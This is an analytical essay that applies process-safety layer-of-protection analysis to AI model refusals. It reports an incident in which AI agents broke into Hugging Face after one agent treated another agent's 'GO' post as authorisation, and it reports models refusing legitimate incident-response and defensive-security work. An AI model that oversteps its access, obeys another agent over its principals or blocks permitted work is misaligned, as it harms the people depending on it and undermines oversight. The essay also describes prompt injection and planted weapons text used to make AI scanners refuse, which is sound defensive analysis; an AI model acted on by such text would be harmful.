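accident frequency = frequency of the cause × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

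Suppose a control fault would overpressurise a vessel once every ten years. The operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred. The vessel then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Bridges and Dowell originated this method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in the 1990s. According to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and only if engineers follow strict rules about what counts as a layer.

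*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, sets three tests for a layer:

- It must be effective, meaning that it can detect the danger, work out what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. An alarm with nobody to respond to it is only part of a layer.
- It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the accident. If a broken tank gauge causes an overflow, an alarm that uses the same gauge gets no credit.
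- It must be auditable, so that people can keep checking that it still works, with realistic tests where necessary.

Even a layer that passes may get only limited credit. The limits below come from the Buncefield guidance, Bridges and colleagues, the British safety regulator HSE and the standard LOPA textbook from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE).

| Layer | PFD an assessor may assume | Condition |
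|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | 0.1 | Independent of the cause and the other layers |
| Operator's action | 0.1 | 0.01 at best, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training |
| Alarm that runs through the ordinary control system | 0.1 at best | Includes the operator's response |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | Adequate design, inspection and maintenance |
| Relief valve with block valves in its pipework | 0.1 | Until an audit shows that staff rarely leave the block valves closed |

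The last row shows how much a layer's PFD can depend on what the assessor counts as part of the layer. Staff close block valves to isolate a relief valve for maintenance, but the relief valve can't work while a block valve is closed. Several companies found that their relief valves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, but that a block valve was wrongly closed about 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag meant to keep it open. For the vessel above, raising the relief valve's PFD to 0.1 makes a burst ten times as likely.

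Bridges and colleagues also complain that companies copy PFDs from handbooks without checking that their own equipment performs as well. A plant's own test records should override the handbook, and a layer that isn't properly maintained should get no credit. The Buncefield guidance also warns that manufacturers' figures may come from idealised conditions. A developer's published refusal rate is similar to a manufacturer's figure, and a company may see a different rate with its own prompts, tools and users.

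### Applying the tests to a refusal

Whether a refusal helps depends on the threat. It can't stop an attack that never reaches the model, and it is too late if the model has already deleted database tables.

Independence from the cause is harder to judge. If an overeager agent decides to delete a shared database, its refusal would have to come from the same judgement that has just failed. Safety training may still make such misjudgements rarer, and an assessor can count that benefit by lowering the estimated frequency of the cause. The Buncefield guidance treats scheduling software for operators this way. It doesn't count the software as a layer, but it allows an assessor to assume that the software makes the operator somewhat more reliable.

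A refusal can count as a layer of protection against planted instructions, because the cause is the attacker's text. The assessor then has to start from the number of planted instructions the agent reads. The number it obeys already excludes the ones it refused, so starting there would count the refusals twice.

Auditability is the criterion refusals meet best, because running a thousand test prompts is much easier than testing a relief valve a thousand times. But the results apply only to the model version, system prompt and tools tested, and the provider may change the model without the customer noticing.

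A PFD can also make refusals look better than they are. HSE uses PFDs for safety systems that a plant needs no more than once a year, and failures per hour for systems in frequent or continuous use. An agent under regular attack is in frequent use. A model that misses 5% of attacks has half the PFD of a typical operator, but with 10,000 attacks a year it fails 500 times. HSE's limit for a control system with no safety rating is one failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years.

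### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers often use the beta factor, β, to allow for events that disable two layers at once. Yang describes it as the probability that a common cause takes out the other channel too. For two similar layers that each fail with probability p, the usual approximation is:

joint failure probability ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. Shared failures matter more as the individual layers improve. If p is 1% and β is 0.1, the joint probability is about 0.11%, or 11 times the 0.01% expected if the layers failed independently. If better engineering cuts p to 0.1%, the joint probability falls to about 0.01%, which is 100 times the independent figure.

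When two layers have the same low miss rate, β is close to the failure correlation, φ. But researchers usually measure φ with both layers running, and an assessor choosing β should also consider events that turn both off. HSE's list of things to check includes shared power supplies, locations and maintenance procedures. For an agent, the equivalents would include a shared settings file, a shared software update, or a single team that decides which safeguards to run.

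Using a beta factor doesn't justify including dependent layers in LOPA. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA can't be used if the layers aren't independent, and that the engineer then needs a more detailed method, such as an event tree, which works through each combination of events separately. They have seen companies split one safety system into two on paper and ignore the computer that both halves shared, which made the PFD look lower. They also let a work team count only once in a scenario. By the same reasoning, an assessor shouldn't count a model's refusal and an LLM judge running on the same model as two independent layers.

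### The case for no credit

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a technical reason not to credit refusals as a security boundary. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it processes instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Training can make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but David C argues that this only adds a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that has none.

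He advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct access to any tool the model can use. He recommends cutting the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have only the tools the company would give a stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system has to stay secure even if the program is hostile, so the security argument for an agent should hold whichever model it uses. The paper also notes that if enforcement works, narrowing an explicit policy's list of permitted actions can't allow anything the old list blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because the new version may comply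 with a request that the old one refused.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that attacks succeeding "only 5% of the time" shouldn't reassure anyone when a single success can leak credentials.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) applied the no-credit rule to its tests of coded checks on agents that sign transactions. It left a strongly safety-trained model out of its main security claim because the model's training, rather than the checks, could have stopped the attacks. With the other three models, attacks succeeded 14.6% to 22.9% of the time without the checks and never with them.

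Giving refusals no credit works well as a rule for setting permissions. A company shouldn't give an agent access that an attacker could use to ruin it, however often the model refuses. The rule works less well for estimating risk, because it produces the same estimate for a model that refuses 95% of attacks and one that refuses none. It also counts no protection when a user asks for malware as a text file, because the sandbox wouldn't block the file and the rule ignores the model's refusal.

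A single successful attack can be enough against deterministic controls too, since one upload through a badly chosen address can leak the same credentials. But engineers can usually fix a faulty rule so that it blocks the same action every time, while training a model usually only makes the failure rarer. That is a good reason to prefer the rule, but refusals still have some expected benefit. David C agrees, since he recommends measures that make a model harder to fool and warns only against products that claim to stop prompt injection.

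### The case for a cap

Anthropic comes close to saying that the credit given to refusals should be capped, though it doesn't propose a number. It advises developers to contain the agent first and steer the model second, and writes that the model layer "can't stand alone". Where containment isn't available, it expects the model layer to "pick up the slack". It describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

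A possible cap on the credit for refusals can be borrowed from process safety. It is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, or a tenfold reduction in risk. This is the usual limit for a human operator, who, like a model, can interpret an unusual situation but sometimes gets it wrong. It is also the limit for an ordinary control system, which is useful but wasn't built to safety standards. The argument for applying 0.1 to refusals is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that it is the right number.

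A cap is useful mainly because published miss rates vary so much. If a model misses 0.1% of attacks in one test and 30% in another, an assessor who uses the lower figure could be wrong by a factor of 300. With a cap, using the lower figure can inflate the credit by at most a factor of ten. The drawback is that a model that misses 0.1% of attacks gets no more credit than one that misses 5%, even if the difference is real.

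The 0.1 cap has to be a limit, not a default value. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the model completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs, a probability of failure on demand of 0.96. An assessor who assumed 0.1 because the rules allowed it would have underestimated that probability nearly tenfold.

A stricter alternative is to assume nothing about how the layers' failures overlap. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach to combining coded rules with uncertain judgements, such as the probability that a document contains personal data. It calculates risk over every joint distribution that fits the known probabilities, and narrows the range only given information about how the judgements are related. With two layers and no such information, the worst case is that everything the better layer misses also gets past the other. The weaker layer then deserves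 no credit until someone measures the overlap. This is too pessimistic as a prediction, but it shows how much of the credit for a second layer depends on assuming independence.

### The case for credit by threat

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that alignment handles cases where the agent recognises an objective as harmful, and that authorisation has to handle the rest. It argues that even a perfectly aligned model can mistake a stranger's text for an authorised command. This division is slightly too strict, because models do recognise and decline many planted instructions, but it explains why it would be a mistake to give refusals the same credit against every threat.

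Persistence matters as well as recognition. If the model misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries three times out of curiosity has a 14% chance of success, and an attacker who tries 100 times is almost certain to succeed. Careless users don't seek out the model's weak points, so an average miss rate predicts their accidents reasonably well if the test cases resemble those accidents.

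An agent can also abandon a refusal under pressure from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. An assessor who had counted the pause as a refusal would have credited it with preventing harm that it only delayed.

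The fullest published example of deciding credit threat by threat is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of the harm, so refusals play no part. Once the model is capable of it, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep the risk below the limit.

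*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out an argument of the latter kind for an imaginary developer. The paper follows the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, and some of its authors work at the institute. The developer specifies the attacker and the harm, describes the safeguards, tests them in two steps, and assembles the evidence into a safety case.

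The attacker in the example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues measure how much time the safeguards cost this person, in three stages:

1. A red team tries to get the model to fulfil a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each member fulfils for a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards.
2. The developer estimates how likely a novice is to cause the harm after a given amount of work, with no assistant and with an assistant that answers everything. It also estimates how long novices are willing to keep trying.
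3. It adds the time spent evading the safeguards and calculates how much risk the assistant still adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would take a novice 30 weeks alone and 20 weeks with an assistant that never refused. If getting past the safeguards adds 8 weeks, the project takes 28 weeks, and the assistant saves the novice only 2 weeks instead of 10. Some novices who would have persisted for 20 weeks will give up before 28. If someone publishes a method that gets past the safeguards on every request, the 8-week delay and the credit refusals deserve for it could both shrink to almost nothing.

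This approach suits refusals because it doesn't require them to be a boundary. It also compares the model with a version trained to answer every request, which the developer has but few outsiders do. But the example covers several safeguards together, including classifiers, identity checks and account bans, so it doesn't show how much refusals contribute on their own. The example also concerns users of an assistant. Someone who plants instructions in a web page doesn't need an account, so the company can't ban them, although it can still limit their attempts by detecting the attack early.

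The threat-based position fits the evidence better than a single figure, but it still needs the cap and the independence test. Combining them gives rough limits like these:

| Threat | Credit for refusals |
|---|---|
| User openly asks for harm | Up to tenfold, if tests with the same model, prompt and tools support it; less for a user who keeps trying |
| Deceived user pastes a harmful instruction | None without evidence from similar cases |
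| Instructions planted in content | Up to tenfold for crude, untargeted attacks; none for setting permissions if one success would be disastrous |
| Harmful step nobody asked for | None as a separate layer; count any benefit as fewer such steps |
| Attack on the surrounding software | None |

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agent faces 10,000 attempts to make it send data to an attacker. The egress filter alone lets through 2% of them, or 200, because some use a permitted address. The model fails to refuse 5%.

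| How the misses overlap | Attempts that get past both | Share of the filter's misses that the model also misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 5% |
| φ = 0.3 | About 102 | 51% |
| Every filter miss is also a refusal miss | 200 | 100% |

The middle row comes from the correlation formula, which gives 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.02% (102 attempts in 10,000).

An assessor should use the PFD in the last column for refusals, because the filter has already stopped everything else. The model's overall miss rate is 5% in all three rows, yet refusals prevent 190 thefts in the first, 98 in the second and none in the third. A cap of 0.1 wouldn't correct for this, because an assessor using it would predict 20 thefts, and with these miss rates even a φ of 0.04 would result in more.

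Attempts that get past the filter may also be harder for the model to recognise, because an upload to a permitted address looks more like ordinary work than an upload to an unknown server. An assessor who hasn't tested refusals on those attempts has little basis for choosing the first row.

Now suppose the filter is completely open in 1% of deployments, perhaps because of a wrong setting, and misses are independent in the rest. Each deployment faces 10,000 attempts.

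| | Thefts without refusals | Thefts with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Filter working (99% of deployments) | 200 | 10 |
| Filter open (1% of deployments) | 10,000 | 500 |
| Average deployment | About 298 | About 15 |

The averages are 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 10,000 and 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 500. This calculation is a small event tree because it treats the filter's two states separately instead of combining them into one miss rate.

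Refusals prevent 190 thefts where the filter works and 9,500 where it is open, or 50 times as many. They prevent more in an open deployment because they also stop obvious attempts that the filter would normally block, even though the model is no better at refusing there. Even if refusals added nothing in the working deployments, because the model refused none of the attempts that the filter missed, they would still cut the average across all deployments from 298 thefts to 203, entirely because of the 1% with open filters. So an assessor can find that refusals add little in a test with a working filter and still have good reason to keep them as a backstop.

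Refusals are still a poor replacement for the filter. An open deployment with refusals has 500 thefts, more than the 200 in a deployment with a working filter and no refusals. And if the attacker only needs to steal a password once, cutting thefts from 10,000 to 500 may make no practical difference.

Refusals are a more useful backstop if someone quickly fixes a failed egress filter. If refusals miss 5% of theft attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that refusals stop every theft is 77% over 5 attempts, 36% over 20 and effectively zero over 10,000. Frequent tests of the filter help by shortening the time that refusals are the only defense.

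All of this assumes that refusals still work where the filter has failed. Suppose half of the open deployments are test systems where someone has also turned off the model's safeguards. The average open deployment then has 5,250 thefts, and the overall average rises from about 15 to about 62. The filter and the model have the same miss rates as before when they are running, so the fourfold increase comes entirely from one decision that affects both layers in 0.5% of deployments.

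### When credit should lapse

An assessor should record exactly what a credit figure applies to and withdraw the credit when that changes. For refusals, the record should cover at least the model version, the system prompt, the tools and where the company runs the agent.

The most obvious reason to withdraw credit is a new model version, which can arrive unannounced. Yang received the wrong version of Opus in 50 batches, and in 36 of them the only sign was a field recording which model had answered each call. His earlier data had no such field, so he couldn't have checked it for the same problem. A company can protect itself by requesting a specific version, logging the version that replies and suspending credit if the two differ.

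Test results for a model may not hold even for the same model on a different service. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* measured a 14.6% attack success rate for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but an earlier run through a different service gave 21.7%. In that run, a different class of attack worked best and the models ranked in reverse order. The paper adds that further training can remove a model's alignment, so a company that fine-tunes a model should go back to giving its refusals no credit.

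Changing the system prompt or harness could matter just as much, judging by the large drop in attacks that OpenAI found with its production versions of both. Adding a tool could also matter, because it gives the model new ways to do harm that earlier tests didn't cover.

If a company switches off safeguards for testing, the assessor should immediately stop giving that system credit for refusals, even if the public product keeps its credit. The assessor should then ask what replaces the refusals. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If responders to the most severe alerts can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

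| Change | What to do before restoring credit |
|---|---|
| New model version, provider or fine-tuning | Repeat the refusal tests, especially on cases the filter would miss |
| Changed system prompt, harness or tools | Repeat the tests in the new setup |
| Safeguards reduced or switched off for testing | Confirm that they are back on; give no credit in the meantime |
| New attack that works on the model | Test it on the company's own agent after any fix |
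| No recent test | Run one; don't carry the old figure forward |

Credit for refusals should also expire, because attackers keep learning even if the company changes nothing. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer keeps a red team working after release and forecasts risk a month ahead, which is how long it allows itself to correct a problem. The month is an arbitrary example, but the evidence should stay valid for at least as long as the company needs to react.

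Ordinary use provides further evidence between tests. Whenever an egress filter blocks an upload that the model should have refused, the filter's log records a refusal failure that did no harm. Bridges and colleagues call the equivalent event in a chemical plant a near miss, and estimate that staff should report 20 to 100 of them for every accident but actually report about two. A company that reviews its filter's logs for blocked theft attempts can learn that refusals are failing more often than expected before the filter lets a theft through. An increase in blocked thefts may only mean that the agent is facing more attacks, so the company also needs to count the attempts that the model refused.

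While credit is suspended, the assessor should set the PFD for refusals to 1 and recalculate. In the worked example, the average rises from about 15 thefts to 298. If the company can't accept that, it should remove some of the agent's access until the new tests are complete.

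## Counting the harm refusals do to defenders

The credit calculated so far covers only the harm that refusals prevent. Models also refuse people defending a system, because investigating an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out. An assessor should subtract the harm this causes, though the evidence that such refusals happen is much better than the evidence of how much harm they do.

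### The logs that commercial models wouldn't analyse

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's responders used AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face says this happened because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

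The team moved to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, and hosted it on Hugging Face's own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at the time, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the company later identified them as Claude Opus and Fable. The July disclosure doesn't specify how long the switch took, so we can't quantify the delay. It also doesn't specify whether the models themselves refused or separate classifiers blocked the requests. An assessor should attribute the harm to refusals only if the models refused.

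The block didn't delay detection, since Hugging Face's monitoring had already flagged the intrusion. Slow analysis can still add to the damage, because responders may not revoke a stolen credential until they know the attacker has it.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes two people who drew broad lessons from the case. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said responders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code or their accounts flagged during an incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

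Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow, because we can't infer from one blocked responder how many attackers the same safeguards stopped. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders, using 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. A program that searched for stock phrases labelled 12.2% of the answers as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

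Models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. Hugging Face's responders would have been wrong to expect the same result for their logs, which were full of attack commands, because the students' questions about logs contained little attack-related language.

| Feature of the prompt | Refused with it | Refused without it |
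|---|---|---|
| A term associated with attacks, such as "exploit" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders) | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A statement of authorisation, among prompts with an attack term | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Surprisingly, models refused more often when students said they had permission. But the published rates imply that only about one prompt in twenty mentioned authorisation and only about ten of those prompts also contained an attack term, so the 50% refusal rate represents about five refusals. The rows also compare different requests, since students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous.

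Campbell and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by having a model rewrite prompts without the statement of authorisation. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% on the same tasks. This is better evidence, but they describe rewriting prompts that a model had already refused, and some of those would probably have succeeded on a second try with the same wording. Larsen's repeated prompts showed how often that can happen. Campbell and colleagues' study supports the claim that stating authorisation didn't reliably reduce refusals, but it is weaker evidence that stating it increases them.

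They also found that attack terms and statements of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.57 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.83. They conclude that models react to how similar a request's meaning is to that of harmful requests, and that keywords alone don't explain the refusals. However, these terms and statements were too rare to predict most refusals, so a word like "exploit" may still have a strong effect where it appears.

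The labels are rough too. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 80% of 200 answers, but they counted 35% of them as refusals, while the program counted 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds. That may be wrong, because the sample can't be typical: the program flagged half the answers in it but only 12.2% of the full set. If they sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, 35% of the flagged ones weren't refusals and 5% of the unflagged ones were. Across the full set, those errors would roughly cancel out.

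More importantly, nobody knows how much these refusals hurt the students. Campbell and colleagues write that they compared teams' refusal rates with their competition scores, but don't report the result. They expect refusals to do more damage to autonomous defensive agents, which might leave a system exposed while reporting the task complete. This is plausible, but they didn't test any agents, and a developer could program an agent to retry or ask for help.

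### What verified defenders can get

A model has good reason to give little weight to a claim of authorisation in a prompt, since attackers make the same claim. The provider therefore has to check who the user is some other way.

Anthropic and OpenAI already ran verification programmes in July 2026. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes complaints that even verified users might get a full answer one day and a refusal to the same request the next. The report also quotes the chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, who explains that defenders ask for working attacks because it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

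On August 10, OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work" and describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's screening around GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each one completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

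| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference, so the model's own refusals must have been enough to block nearly all of these requests. A defender who needs this kind of help has to use a differently trained model. But the test doesn't show how well Daybreak Blue handles malware analysis or incident response, which are among the jobs OpenAI recommends it for, so we can't tell whether it would have helped Hugging Face.

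Providers have widened access further since then. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Anthropic (2026) followed in October with a programme offering frontier models and on-site engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a newer model trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

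A team that gets a less restricted model loses some of the protection of refusals, so an assessor should give refusals less credit in that system. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment. It advises customers to isolate them from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to have an automatic reviewer check actions that go outside the sandbox. Since September 1, it has also required individual Daybreak users to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. This is sensible because anyone who took over a verified account would get the same reduced refusals.

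### Preparing a fallback model

Verification may take too long if a company applies during an attack, and even a verified user can get a refusal. Hugging Face recommends that companies test a capable model and have it ready to run on their own hardware before an incident.

Some practitioners instead stay on an older hosted model. SC Media quotes one who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. But Anthropic's later models have generally been better at resisting planted instructions, which people who analyse attackers' files are more likely than most to encounter. The provider could also withdraw the old model, whereas a company can keep an open-weight model for as long as it has the hardware to run it.

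A realistic test would give the fallback model the logs from a past incident and compare its answers with what investigators found. A model that never refuses but misidentifies the stolen credentials could do more harm than one that refuses. The fallback should also run in a sandbox without network access, since an attacker may have written some of the text in the logs.

### Text planted to make scanners refuse

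In August 2026, the security company ESET described an attempt to use refusals to hide malware. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The request was in a comment, which computers ignore when they run a script. ESET concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse and stop analyzing the file before it reached the malicious code. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker but gave no example of a scanner that missed the malware because of it.

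In an earlier case, in June, spyware began with text about nuclear and biological weapons. According to an analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), the trick is practical against tools that rely on a language model first and don't isolate the file as untrusted text. Conventional checks, such as searching for known patterns or monitoring what a program does, still work.

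The more consistently a model refuses requests about nuclear weapons, the more confident an attacker can be that this trick will make it stop reading. So a high refusal rate, which is good evidence of protection in a chatbot, may be a weakness in a malware scanner.

The damage depends on what the scanner does when the model gives no verdict. A scanner that passes the file as clean fails open, as some sandboxes do. ESET advises that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe, and that a lack of output should trigger further checks. A scanner that follows this advice would treat the refusal as an alert, hold the file and send it to other tools. The planted request for weapons could then help the defender, because few harmless scripts contain one.

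The extra checks may take little work. If a scanner reads 10,000 harmless files a day and the model refuses 0.2% of them, to use invented numbers, that adds 20 checks a day. An attacker could create a backlog by planting the same text in thousands of harmless files, so the next check should be automatic, and a person should review only the files that still look suspicious. The scanner should also confirm that the model read the whole file, since it might stop partway and still return a verdict on the part it read.

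### Comparing the costs with those of coded controls

Deterministic controls block legitimate work too. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiment, the sandbox alone blocked half of the ordinary tasks because they needed the network. Isolation can also shut out a company's monitoring software. The sandbox result is not comparable with the 12.2% of defensive prompts that models refused, because both figures depend on which tasks the researchers chose.

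Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* quotes Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, as saying some other security layers may be cheaper, easier to set up and more reliable than complex AI models. He gives no figures, and ESET sells products that combine such layers.

A clearer difference is who can fix the problem. An administrator can usually tell from a sandbox's rules whether it will block a site that responders need, and can add an exception before an incident. A customer can't edit a provider's model, and the model may refuse a request during an attack that it accepted in a rehearsal.

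An assessor can make a rough estimate of the cost of refusals during incidents:

yearly cost = incidents per year × chance that refusals block the work × hours lost × harm per hour

Suppose a company has two incidents a year, refusals block the analysis in half of them, each block causes a 12-hour delay, and each hour of delay does $20,000 of damage. The yearly cost is 2 × 0.5 × 12 × $20,000 = $240,000. If a tested fallback model cuts the delay to half an hour, the cost falls to $10,000, even though the original model refuses just as often. These numbers are invented, and the length of the delay is the hardest to estimate because Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include it.

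Refusals harm defenders in the systems that do security work. An ordinary coding agent may rarely handle malware, so a company can leave that agent's refusals in place and give only its incident responders a less restricted model that runs in isolation.

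## Checking whether refusals lead people to weaken other controls

Keeping refusals in a coding agent could still make it less secure if people respond by loosening the sandbox or the permission rules. An assessor would have to subtract the resulting harm from the credit given to refusals. But people loosen controls for several reasons, and each explanation needs different evidence:

- People may trust a model that behaves well and decide that it needs fewer limits. To show this, a study would have to find that people set looser controls around a better-behaved model than around a worse one.
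- People may get tired of approval prompts and approve everything. If so, they should catch fewer dangerous actions as the prompts add up.
- Organisations may replace a limit enforced by code with a classifier or a model's training. The evidence for this would be records of which limits they removed and why.

### What Claude Code users do with prompts

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, then raised the figure to 97% in August 2026. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission checks.

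Many of the hand-written rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost any code to run. If they are shares of only the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of all active users have a rule that broad.

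Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Fatigue explains this difference better than trust does, since users who had stopped checking because they trusted Claude would presumably approve its plans too. The comparison is imperfect because users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

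Incident reports also suggest that people turn off approval prompts for convenience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

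None of this shows that refusals led people to loosen controls. Neither source records whether users had seen the model refuse anything. Models have little reason to refuse ordinary coding requests, so many people who turned off the checks may never have seen a refusal.

The best evidence on the effect of trust comes from a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), conducted after interviews with 18 software practitioners. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 55.1% if safeguards limited risky actions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and trust in a vendor covers much more than refusals. Even more respondents, 82.2%, said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or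 isolated environment. So sandboxes also make people less cautious, which is reasonable as long as the sandbox works.

New users let Claude Code run a whole session without approvals about 20% of the time, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic found that experienced users approve automatically roughly twice as often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped supervising it. They may trust the agent more, be more tired of approving commands, and know better which commands are safe, but usage data can't separate these explanations.

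### What auto mode checks

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Many actions skip the classifier, including read-only tool calls, edits inside the project folder, and commands that match a narrow allow rule. Anthropic sets aside broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, so that the classifier can review those commands.

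Anthropic designed the classifier to interrupt people rarely, which made it miss more harmful actions. Its quick first stage missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. This may be the right choice, since people tend to turn off a safeguard that keeps stopping their work, but it means that users' impatience has affected the classifier's design as well as the settings.

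### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands. The testers caught 13.6% of them, and the classifier caught 89%. The table uses Anthropic's totals to fill in the overlap between what the testers and the classifier caught.

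| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, and adding human review would have cut that to 110. A company that kept both would gain very little from its reviewers if they were as inattentive as these testers.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of fatigue. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason people did badly, because they approved about 83% of them even near the start. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood the commands.

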